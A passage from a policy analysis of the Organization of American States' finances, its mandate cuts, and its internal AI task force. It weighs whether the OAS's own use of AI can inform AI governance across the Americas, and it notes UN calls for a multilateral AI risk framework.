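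The savings are a large part of the appeal. In June 2025 Ramdin said that the organization had "barely $90 million when at least $120 million is required", as quoted in Antiguan Trumpet's *OAS SG outlines comprehensive financial reform strategy*. Quota funding, the money that member states must contribute, is capped at $93 million for 2027. That is only $3 million more than the amount he called too little, and inflation will probably absorb the increase. Authorized spending is $94.3 million, so the remaining $1.3 million has to come from other income.

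The organization has also cut its mandates from more than 360 to 77, following Ramdin's promise as a candidate to create a leaner structure tied to what member states had asked for. The number of mandates is a poor measure of work. If governments merge ten resolutions on training into one and the courses continue, staff are spared little more than some reporting, whereas ending a program reduces their work much more. For digital policy, it matters a lot whether cybersecurity and AI keep their own mandates, because they could more easily lose staff if they become a line in broader ones.

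Ramdin raised the task force again in his speech to the General Assembly in Panama on 22 June. Delegates met amid doubts about the organization's relevance and finances, and his main message was institutional reform, according to Suero Acosta (2026), in *La OEA abre su Asamblea General bajo la sombra de Donald Trump*. Del Aguila (2026), writing about the opening for the democracy institute International IDEA, heard an appeal for coordinated action and multilateral cooperation. In this setting, the task force partly served to show governments that the Secretariat was trying to do more with their money. Nation News reported that, in a statement issued before the Assembly, the Secretariat had reaffirmed its commitment to the principles and rules of the OAS Charter and praised Ramdin's record.

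### Can an office project help the hemisphere?

One objection is that using AI in OAS offices is not AI policy for the Americas. Faster translation in Washington does not help a woman in Lima whose bank's software rejects her loan application, or a ministry in Belize that has to decide whether to buy a system for detecting benefit fraud. In 2024, governments asked the OAS for an inter-American AI agenda and model frameworks they could adapt, and did not ask it to start with its own administrative work.

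The OAS has done work closer to this. According to RIAL, the OAS's network of labor ministries, it held a workshop in Bogotá organized by the OAS's integral development staff and Colombia's labor ministry. RIAL's *Artificial Intelligence, digital platforms and labor rights in the Americas* has separate recommendations on jobs and skills, platform work, and how labor ministries could use AI themselves.

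That last subject is also the best argument for the task force. An organization short of money and expertise gives poor advice about tools it has never managed. Most governments in the region will never regulate a company that builds advanced AI, but all of them have civil servants who use chatbots. Many need a short rule about what their staff may type into them. The Secretariat now has to write such a rule for itself, in four languages and on a small budget. A small Caribbean ministry could probably learn more from that than from a European Union law.

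This only works if the lessons are shared outside the Secretariat. The Secretariat would have to publish its rules, contract terms and pilot results, including the failures, and the GEALC Network could then pass them to the officials who need them. If the task force only reports savings to the budget committee, the objection is right. Internal competence also probably doesn't have to come first. Twelve countries could work on digital identity, and 30 could take part in a cybersecurity assessment, without waiting for the Secretariat to train its staff.

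Lack of money is a weaker excuse for saying little, since a Secretary General can speak about AI for free. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did so in an OAS member state in November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-chaired. According to El Punto Crítico's *Urge António Guterres marco global para regular inteligencia artificial* (2026), he urged governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres can't make governments negotiate any more than Ramdin can, but his request was specific enough for them to accept or refuse. Ramdin could make a similar request to the ministers of the Americas without a vote or a larger budget.
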